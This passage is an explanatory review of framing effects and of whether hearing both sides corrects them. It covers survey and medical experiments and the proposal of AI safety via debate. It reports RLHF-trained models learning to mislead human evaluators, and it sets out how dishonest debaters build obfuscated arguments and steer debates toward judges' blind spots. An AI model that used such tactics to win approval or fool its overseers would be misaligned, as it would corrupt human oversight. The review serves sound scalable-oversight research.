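# Does Hearing Both Sides Correct Framing Effects?

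## Framing effects and three tests of a correction

A framing effect is a change in people's judgments or choices caused by how someone presents a question. Social scientists have documented such effects for decades in surveys, laboratory experiments and political campaigns. A familiar remedy is to let the other side present the question too before anyone decides, as in trials, election debates and newspaper articles that quote both camps. Hearing an opponent might bring judgments closer to the truth, or it might only change which presentation sways people, and a researcher who measures the wrong thing can mistake one result for the other.

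The best-known example of a framing effect is the disease problem, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. In a questionnaire, they asked university students how to respond to an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B. A separate group of 155 read the same story but chose between Programs C and D. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

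Options A and C are the same, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, and B and D are also the same. Switching from counting survivors to counting deaths reduced support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. Every option leaves 200 people alive on average, so the choice depends on how people feel about risk, which the wording changed.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life adds less than the one before. Saving 200 lives then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain rescue look better than a one-third chance at the larger one. By the same reasoning 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people who think in deaths would rather gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

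Seeing both descriptions does not necessarily remove the framing effect. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that it persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents who noticed the conflict were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. However, the respondents answered each version separately, which is a different task from giving one verdict while considering both descriptions together.

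### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

The disease problem uses equivalence frames, meaning two descriptions of the same facts. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) gives everyday examples such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. He also cites American surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48% of people would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

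Most political framing is emphasis framing, which stresses one real consideration over another. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. People's opinions about such a rally can depend on which concern they have in mind, but the two stories raise different concerns rather than wording the same fact differently. A town can have good reason both to protect speech and to fear violence, so someone who turns against the rally after thinking harder about the violence has responded to a reason.

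This is why only equivalence frames give clear evidence of a mistake. If a person's preference reverses while the facts stay fixed, an observer can tell that the person has made a mistake without knowing which preference is better. A reversal under emphasis frames does not imply a mistake. Druckman interprets the evidence as showing isolated cases of incompetence, but he concludes that citizens more generally use frames in a reasoned way.

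An old survey result that Druckman discusses shows how hard the emphasis case can be to judge. When asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, 36% of Americans said yes. The figure rose to 73% among people who had just answered whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Druckman classes this as closer to an emphasis effect, because the earlier question brought a norm of evenhandedness to mind. One could equally well call the 73% a correction, since respondents had now thought about reciprocity, or the product of a well-placed question. The survey figures are not enough to decide between these descriptions.

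Adding the opposing presentation also affects readers differently in the two cases. A careful reader could already work out "400 will die" from "200 will be saved", so adding the second version can at most make the equivalence visible. The public-order story may introduce a consideration that someone who had read only about free speech had not weighed at all.

### What "hearing both sides" can consist of

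Researchers have used this heading for quite different procedures. The simplest is dual frames, in which the same person sees both sides' frames in equal number and then decides. A participant in a Klan experiment would see both the free-speech story and the public-order story. Neither story includes a rebuttal of the other, so the participant has to compare them.

In a two-sided message, a single advocate mentions the opposing arguments. The message is refutational if it answers them and non-refutational if it only acknowledges them. The audience hears objections, but the advocate who chose and worded them wants them to fail and may well have picked weak ones.

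In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. If the debate includes rebuttal, each advocate can attack the other's arguments. Suppose an advocate for the gamble in the disease problem tells the judge that the safe program condemns 400 people to death. The opponent has an incentive to reply that the same program saves 200, and that the gamble will probably kill everyone. Dual frames would give the judge both descriptions of the program but leave the judge to notice that they match. The theoretical case for debate rests largely on the advocates' incentive to expose each other's errors, though a skilled advocate can also use rebuttal to confuse the judge.

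### Invariance, moderation and accuracy

There are at least three things one could mean by saying that such a procedure corrects a framing effect.

One test is invariance, which means that the verdict no longer depends on the frame. Kahneman and Tversky define it for choices: people who recognize two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together should have the same preference when they see either version alone. Once everybody sees both frames, there is no frame-A group to compare with a frame-B group, so the procedure can look invariant only because the experimenter has stopped varying the frame. To test invariance, the experimenter has to vary something else that should not matter, such as which frame comes first or which side has the more polished advocate, and check whether verdicts change.

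Moderation is a weaker requirement. The verdict after hearing both sides should fall between the verdicts people give after hearing each side alone. This is a natural measure in political experiments with dual frames, where there is often no agreed right answer.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match an answer known independently of the judges. The disease problem cannot be used to measure it, because neither attitude to risk is correct.

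A result can pass the moderation test and provide no evidence about accuracy. Suppose 70% of people say yes to a factual question under frame A, 40% under frame B, and 55% after seeing both.

| Presentation | Say yes | Correct, if the answer is yes | Correct, if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A alone | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Frame B alone | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Average of the two one-sided groups | 55% | 55% | 45% |
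| Both frames | 55% | 55% | 45% |

The 55% is exactly as accurate as showing each person one frame chosen by coin flip, whichever answer is true. People who would have seen the misleading frame do better, people who would have seen the helpful one do worse, and the two changes cancel. Hearing both sides improves on the coin flip only if the combined verdict moves from the midpoint toward the truth.

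The share of people who say yes after seeing both frames may even have to fall outside the range between the two single-frame results. If the correct answer is yes, and seeing the frames side by side exposes a mistake in frame B, then perhaps 85% of people will say yes. That result fails the moderation test but is the most accurate of the three. Judgments can also be invariant without being accurate. A jury that convicts every defendant is unaffected by the lawyers' framing but is wrong about every innocent defendant.

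Some framing problems do have a right answer, and Tversky and Kahneman included a good example in the 1981 paper. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second, and 73% did both. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When the researchers added up each pair and offered the two totals to a new group of 86 people, all 86 picked the better one.

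Here, changing the presentation improved accuracy by putting both options into a common form that made the answer easy to see. No opposing advocate took part. An opponent in a debate might restate the options this way, but might instead offer another misleading description, and a judge who averaged the two misleading descriptions would be no more accurate.

### Separating frame shift from accuracy

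Even when the right answer is known, a rise in accuracy can mislead. A more fluent style of explanation, for example, might make people agree with whatever it accompanies. If an experimenter uses it only for correct answers, accuracy rises and the style appears to help people find the truth. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by giving the same presentation sometimes to the correct side and sometimes to the wrong side, and reporting the two cases separately.

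Write *q* for the share of questions on which the presentation supports the correct answer, *r* for the share of people who side with it when it is right, and *w* for the share who side with it when it is wrong. Then

accuracy = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*).

A pure frame shift raises *r* and *w* by the same amount, say 10 points each. Accuracy then rises by 5 points if the presentation is right three-quarters of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 5 points if it is right a quarter of the time, even though people's ability to tell right from wrong hasn't changed. In the balanced case, the formula reduces to one half plus half the gap between *r* and *w*, so accuracy can improve only if people side with the presentation more selectively. A fair test of persuasion therefore assigns the presentation the wrong answer about half the time.

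Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment in which 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also read explanations of the advice. The explanations made decisions more accurate, but they also made people follow the advice more whether or not it was correct. Because the system was usually right, following it more often was enough to raise accuracy. The same increase would have gained nothing if the system had been right only half the time.

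The same experiment also tested something closer to hearing both sides. Some participants could see the system's separate assessments of the photographs and of the car's specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, while seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Since agreement had no bearing on whether the advice was right, participants were correct to ignore disagreement but wrong to rely more on the advice when the assessments agreed.

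*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separates frame shifts from corrections more cleanly, using a fully crossed design. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictitious language model. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, which is a frame shift. Sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, as a correction should.

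Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because an opponent can point out contradictions, but three explanations are thin evidence.

### Why AI researchers care

Developers train many language models partly on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's responses, and the developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that this method assumes the ratings reflect the qualities the developers want. The assumption is weakest where raters cannot check an answer and have to go by how well it is explained. Training may then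 reward the explanation more than the answer, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the method makes models more persuasive.

An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found the effect directly. Training of this kind raised human approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 points, depending on the task, but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes after the model was trained, and their error rate on programming problems rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models in that experiment are now old, but the problem persists in people. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, participants still relied more on wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. One proposal is to have a second model argue against the first before the person gives a verdict.

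## Three views of what hearing both sides does

Researchers disagree about what a second advocate would add. Some expect competition to expose the weaker case, because a false claim gives an opponent something to attack. Others expect it only to change which presentation wins, because the more skilful side keeps its advantage. A third group thinks either can happen, depending on who the advocates are, what they know and how much of it the judge can check. The same disagreement applies to courts and election campaigns, but AI researchers have stated the positions most precisely, because they hope to train models with this procedure and need to know what it would reward.

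### Competition exposes the weaker case

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the optimistic view its most exact form. They were working at the AI company OpenAI and wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Their proposal is a game with five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
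3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and each system tries to win as often as it can.

Developers need the debates only for training. Afterwards they can use the answer without a debate. No debater has to defend a falsehood, whereas a lawyer with a guilty client still argues for acquittal. Irving and colleagues hope that the best way to win is to give the right answer and defend it well. This depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. OpenAI compared the judge to a jury that hears expert witnesses. The jurors could not do the experts' work, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better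 argument.

In their example, a judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's reply would have chosen Alaska by mistake. The exchange ends when one side realizes it can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

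The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if both debaters are strong, because each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the judge needs only the result on that line. Someone who can't evaluate individual moves in the board game Go can still watch two experts finish a game and count the score. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come as two-player games with a winner and a loser.

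If the central claim is true, using a misleading frame in a debate is risky, because the opponent can win by pointing out what it leaves out. An opponent can also help the judge by presenting no contrary evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) explains that a judge who hears only one advocate and sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the advocate is hiding it. If a competent opponent also presents none, the judge has more reason to think none exists, because the opponent would have wanted to present it.

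A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge could gain. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

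Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A judge alone can settle only problems that are quick to solve. With one advocate who supplies a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two opposed advocates and enough turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a far larger class that contains whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the advocates play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

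Their 2018 experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest debater and a liar saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won on 74.4%. The liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, a restriction few political advocates face. Researchers have since tested written debates with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people became more accurate after reading a debate but not after hearing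 only one advocate.

### Arguments too large to check

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, and with unlimited computing power he always does. But real debaters often know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran into this problem in *Debate update* when they tested the game on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They had already changed the rules to stop dishonest tactics such as evading questions and using a word in two senses. But dishonest debaters could still build an "obfuscated argument", which has a great many steps, only a few of which are wrong, and neither debater can find the wrong ones.

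In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, two debaters argue over whether a huge number has smaller prime factors. The honest debater cites a standard test which proves that it does, though the test doesn't reveal them. The liar picks some value X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, which is much harder than running the test. The liar then says that the honest proof must also contain a wrong step that is hard to identify. Barnes and Christiano don't think a judge would fall for this example, because the two arguments look so different, but they report that they could construct less conspicuous examples for every physics question they studied.

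A method from formal logic shows why such arguments are easy to make. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The liar then defends each of them in the same way, using new statements with even odds, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

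The judge could still reject such arguments if honest ones were short. But experts often rely on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, so spelling out their reasons also takes many steps. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to expect. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not invalidate it. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument.

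*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so they can no longer focus on one small part of a very large argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues still narrow the debate to one subclaim at a time, but they no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins.

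This defeats the recipe with A and F. Bob can give even odds to both "A" and "if A, then F", and Alice, who chose A because she couldn't tell whether it was true, can't show that his odds are too high or too low. Her ignorance of where the flaw lies used to protect her, but now it makes her lose the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

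The protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can cast doubt on a correct argument too. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance instead of 100%, and the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. Alice would have to prove that 99% is too low for some step. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. At least one stable way of breaking up the problem must exist, and Alice must be able to find it. If none exists, the procedure rejects a true claim.

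The reply also assumes that people answer the small final questions correctly and that training leads the debaters to play close to their best strategies. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Supporters still regard the matter as open. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs in order to work.

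### Competition only changes which presentation wins

Sceptics of debate point out that giving both advocates the same number of turns doesn't make them equally skilled. Neither wins merely because the judge never heard the other, but one may still write better, choose more memorable comparisons or know which concern will worry this particular judge. Those skills work on either side of a question, so if the better advocate is wrong, adding a clumsy opponent may do little except make the verdict look fair.

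Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with written debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's case to make it longer, add jargon, include fallacies or exploit first impressions. Although the 369 readers saw both sides, this reframing moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. But the researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacies or object to the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. The result shows that a debate does not automatically protect readers from framing, but the study didn't test how well an opponent who could respond to the rewritten case would protect them.

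Irving and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger Alice could lie in ways that Bob can't refute. They can easily match AI debaters by having a model debate a copy of itself, but courts and election campaigns have no comparable way to match the two sides.

Even when the debaters are equally matched, the outcome depends on the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not to refute it. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues raise this worry and a related one about the rules of their game, in which a debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. A judge who has heard one moving point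 and one weak point may still believe the moving one after the weak one is refuted.

Irving returned to the problem in a 2019 paper with Amanda Askell about what debate requires of people. UK AISI has since used the paper as a starting point for its research agenda in cognitive science, which describes debate and similar methods as ways to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. These methods don't help if people are unreliable on the easier problems too, however clever the debaters are.

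Systematic errors are the most worrying. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on his research at UK AISI, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge answers 99 out of 100 small questions correctly. If the errors are random and unpredictable, a long debate will usually end on a question that the judge gets right. If the judge always fails on the same kind of question, a dishonest debater can try to steer the debate to a question of that kind. Average accuracy is then a poor guide to how the judge will do in a debate, because the dishonest debater is choosing the questions. Carro and colleagues call this tactic "judge hacking" and credit the analysis to a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

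The 2018 experiment with digits had an example of this. The classifier's errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits when it saw random pixels, but in the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The rules kept an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, and the liar came to exploit this just by searching for winning moves.

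In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for rules that would tolerate such errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He suggests letting Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, tamper with some of the judge's answers. An argument that survives the tampering does not depend on the judge being right at a few crucial points. Wei Dai, another researcher, asked how anyone would choose ε. If it is set too low, exploitable errors remain, and if it is set too high, Bob can defeat good arguments. Framing effects are partly an easier case, because psychologists know where some of them occur. A procedure could restate every count of deaths as a count of survivors before the judge saw it, without having to bound the judge's other errors.

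Voudouris's partial remedy is a jury. If eleven jurors each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time. But on a question where they share a bias, each might have only a 40% chance. The majority would then be right 25% of the time, and adding jurors would lower that further. A framing effect that moves most people in the same direction is this kind of error.

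A judge can also fail even when the honest side has argued well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined 12 logic problems on which an AI judge had reached the wrong verdict after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. That judge was an early-2024 model. Carro and colleagues found that debate made one more recent AI judge significantly more accurate but made little difference to the accuracy of most of the others.

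### The result depends on the conditions

Both camps can point to real cases, and which is right depends partly on two conditions. The first, which the optimists themselves insist on, is that the two sides are comparably strong. The second is that the judge can check something. Irving and colleagues point out that two people can't usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if neither can show the coin. The honest debater in the digit experiment could show real pixels, and a lawyer can produce a signed letter. An advocate who can only assert that the letter exists is in a much weaker position, even if the assertion is true.

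The effect of hearing both sides also depends on whether the advocates know more than the judge. Many experiments create this gap by letting debaters quote from a text that the judge can't read. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate does well in such experiments because the debaters reveal hidden evidence. They add that its gains over consultancy have been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. Carro and colleagues, citing the same work, say debate helped in those areas only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

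Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. They also think it may work best when the debaters are somewhat more able than the judge, because debaters who are no better have little to add and the judge can't follow debaters who are much better. They call this reading tentative, since they did not vary this gap in ability directly.

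A small model makes it easier to see what each condition contributes. Suppose that

log-odds of a correct verdict = *t* + *r*.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct verdict divided by the chance of a wrong one. Zero means even odds, and a positive value means a correct verdict is more likely than not. The pull of the evidence is *t*. Here *r*, which earlier stood for a share of people, is the correct side's advantage in advocacy, and it is negative if the wrong side argues better. In this example *t* is 0.4, so the evidence alone gives odds of about 3 to 2 in favour of a correct verdict. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

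| Who argues | *t* | *r* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal advocates | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| Two advocates, the correct side better | 0.4 | 0.8 | 77% |
| Two advocates, the wrong side better | 0.4 | −0.8 | 40% |
| One advocate, arguing for the right answer | 0.4 | 1.2 | 83% |
| One advocate, arguing for the wrong answer | 0.4 | −1.2 | 31% |

The last two rows describe consultancy. If the single advocate is wrong half the time, verdicts are correct 57% of the time on average, but they swing by 52 points depending on which answer the advocate was assigned. Two equally strong advocates would remove the swing. Real opponents are only roughly equal, but even if one has an advantage of 0.2, verdicts are correct 65% of the time when the stronger advocate is right and 55% when the stronger advocate is wrong. The swing falls to 10 points, while average accuracy rises only from 57% to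 60%. Debate would therefore look very successful in an experiment that measured frame shift, but an experiment that measured accuracy might not detect any benefit.

A judge who read the same evidence without advocates would also be right 60% of the time. In this model, equal advocates can improve on that only by increasing *t*. If cross-examination brings out a fact that raises *t* to 1.6, the judge is right 83% of the time. If the judge has a prejudice that outweighs the evidence and lowers *t* to −0.4, the judge is right only 40% of the time, even with equal advocates.

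The optimists' central claim is, in effect, that debate raises *t*, or that *r* tends to be positive because the truth is easier to argue for. Sceptics reply that *r* depends on who argues better, and that skilled debaters can make *t* negative by steering the debate toward the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues analysed their detective stories with an equation of the same form. The 8.6-point shift they found corresponds to an *r* of about 0.35, if readers would otherwise have split evenly. That is nearly as large as the pull of the evidence in the example. The model leaves out the important possibility that a skilled advocate may find better evidence as well as present it better, so that *t* and *r* rise together.

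### What remains in dispute

Whether opposing frames cancel is the simplest open question, because dual frames involve no rebuttal. If they cancel, *r* is close to zero for anyone who has seen both. But frames differ in strength, and a strong frame shown with a weak one may leave people close to where the strong one alone would have put them. Even full cancellation would only return people to *t*, which depends on their own prejudices as well as the evidence.

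Researchers also disagree about whether being true makes a position easier to argue persuasively. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. The advantage may therefore come from belief rather than truth, in which case a model that believes something false would argue for it just as well. In direct comparisons, however, arguments that went against a model's beliefs were rated higher for quality, so the higher-rated arguments were not always more persuasive.

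Carro and colleagues (2026) report a result that they think could challenge the central claim more directly. Panels of identical AI judges discussed a case after reading the debate. In panels of seven, minority judges with the correct view gave it up 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the wrong view adopted the correct one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models. This is weak evidence against a claim about debate, because the researchers attribute most of the switching to conformity with the majority, and the judges, unlike debaters, were not rewarded for refuting each other.

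The dispute over skill is harder to settle. Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in their debates to poor work by the debater on the correct side, usually a bad choice of quotations. That suggests better debaters would lead judges to more correct verdicts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, likewise read the central claim as a hypothesis about "the limit of optimal debate". This makes the claim difficult to refute, since its defenders can attribute any failure to debaters who were not good enough. Irving and colleagues admit that real systems will only approximate optimal play, and that their hope for honest behaviour under those conditions is "far from a solid argument". They also concede that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. A fair test would improve both sides' skill equally and see whether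 accuracy rises.

That test needs questions with known answers, and many of the questions people most want to debate have none. Irving and colleagues propose asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If a judge's opinion still swings toward whichever side spoke last, the debate has settled nothing. This is easy to measure, but a judge who ignored both sides would pass. They also suggest choosing questions on which people are prone to bias and checking whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. For equivalence frames, an experimenter can do this without knowing the right answer. For most moral questions, people would first have to agree on which opinions count as biased.

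## Whether opposing frames cancel each other out

Framing experiments usually present each participant with only one side, although anyone who follows a real controversy is likely to hear both. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) criticized this in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* and tested the effect of hearing both sides in a telephone survey of Americans. One question was about government spending on the poor, and another was about letting an extremist group hold a rally. Before the rally question, some people heard that free speech was at stake, some heard about the risk to public safety, and some heard both.

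People who heard only one frame moved toward it. People who heard both gave answers close to those of people who had heard neither, so the two frames roughly cancelled each other out.

Sniderman and Theriault also claimed that people who hear both frames choose according to their own values. They found that people's general political outlook predicted their answers better when they had heard both sides. They argued that a single frame can lead someone to overlook a value that matters to them, and that the second frame reminds them of it. To see what this adds to the averages, suppose half the public cares most about liberty and half about order.

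| Frames heard | Liberty-minded people who would allow the rally | Order-minded people who would allow it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech only | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Public safety only | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Both | 80% | 20% | 50% |

In the last row, the gap between the two kinds of people doubles from 30 points to 60, which means that most of them chose according to what they care about. The overall 50% doesn't show this, because it is the midpoint of the two one-sided results and could also come from people being confused or splitting the difference. On a question with no correct answer, choosing by what they care about may be the closest people can get to accuracy.

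Hearing opposing frames helps people choose by their values only if each value belongs to one side. Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues, in *Value Poaching*, studied a dispute over extreme anti-immigrant speech in which supporters and opponents of the speech both appealed to free expression and democracy. The framing changed what the 503 participants thought these values required, which affected how much of the speech they would tolerate. Someone who wants to protect democracy can't choose by that value until they have decided whether a ban protects or damages it, which is the point on which the frames differ. Values also don't settle factual questions. Someone who values order and opposes a rally because they expect violence may be wrong about the violence.

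### Two descriptions of the same facts

With equivalence frames, a second description could change people's minds just by making them notice that the first one was optional, without appealing to opposing values. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, gave people problems like the disease problem, worded as either gains or losses. Some answered alone after reading one version. Some also read a counterframe, which restated the problem in the opposite terms. Others discussed the problem before answering, in small groups whose members had read either the same version or different ones.

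People who answered alone showed the usual framing effect. The counterframe greatly reduced the effect and sometimes removed it, and so did talking with people who had read the other version. Discussion among people who had all read the same version worked less reliably. Druckman and Nelson had found much the same with emphasis frames in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), where people read an article that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests. Conversation eliminated the article's effect only when the group included readers of both versions. It seems that discussion isn't enough unless someone in the group brings the other description.

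Druckman's counterframe condition is a proper test of invariance because he still varied which version people read first. His respondents had to give one answer after reading both versions, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's answered each version separately and could keep two conflicting answers.

The framing effect disappears when two groups come to agree, whether they meet in the middle or one group adopts the other's view. Its disappearance therefore doesn't show which view they settled on.

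Medical researchers have studied this more directly because the words doctors use to describe risks can affect treatment. In an example Kahneman and Tversky discuss, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term prospects, but some patients die during or soon after the operation. When shown survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when shown death rates.

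In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding and Hypothetical Treatment Choice*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) showed people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia graphs of how patients fared over time with and without preventive surgery. One group saw survival curves, another saw mortality curves and a third saw both. The researchers then asked participants factual questions about the graphs and whether they would choose the surgery.

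People who saw both survival and mortality curves resembled those who saw only survival curves, rather than falling between the other two groups. Both groups answered the factual questions more accurately than the mortality-only group and were more inclined to choose surgery. Perhaps survival curves are easier to read, and people given both kinds relied on the one they understood, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

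This is one of the few dual-frame results that includes a measure of accuracy, since the questions about the graphs had right answers. Showing both graphs gave better understanding than showing one chosen by coin flip, but no clear advantage over showing everyone the survival graph. A second frame is useful here mainly when a doctor doesn't know which description a patient will understand. The difference in treatment choice is harder to interpret. Better understanding may have led people toward surgery, but so might the more hopeful look of a survival curve, and whether the surgery was worth having depends on the patient.

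The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, criteria for leaflets and other materials that help patients choose, recommend giving risks in both positive and negative terms. That seems sensible even on this evidence, because it takes little effort and hides nothing. It may not change much, however, since *Framing of Health Information Messages* (Akl et al., 2011), a review of 35 studies, concluded that positive or negative wording may have little if any consistent effect on what patients do.

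### When one frame is stronger

Sniderman and Theriault had matched strong frames with strong ones, since most people accept both free speech and public safety as serious reasons. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, asked what happens when one frame is stronger than the other. Their two experiments, with 869 and 1,277 participants, concerned a policy to limit urban growth and a rally by an extremist group.

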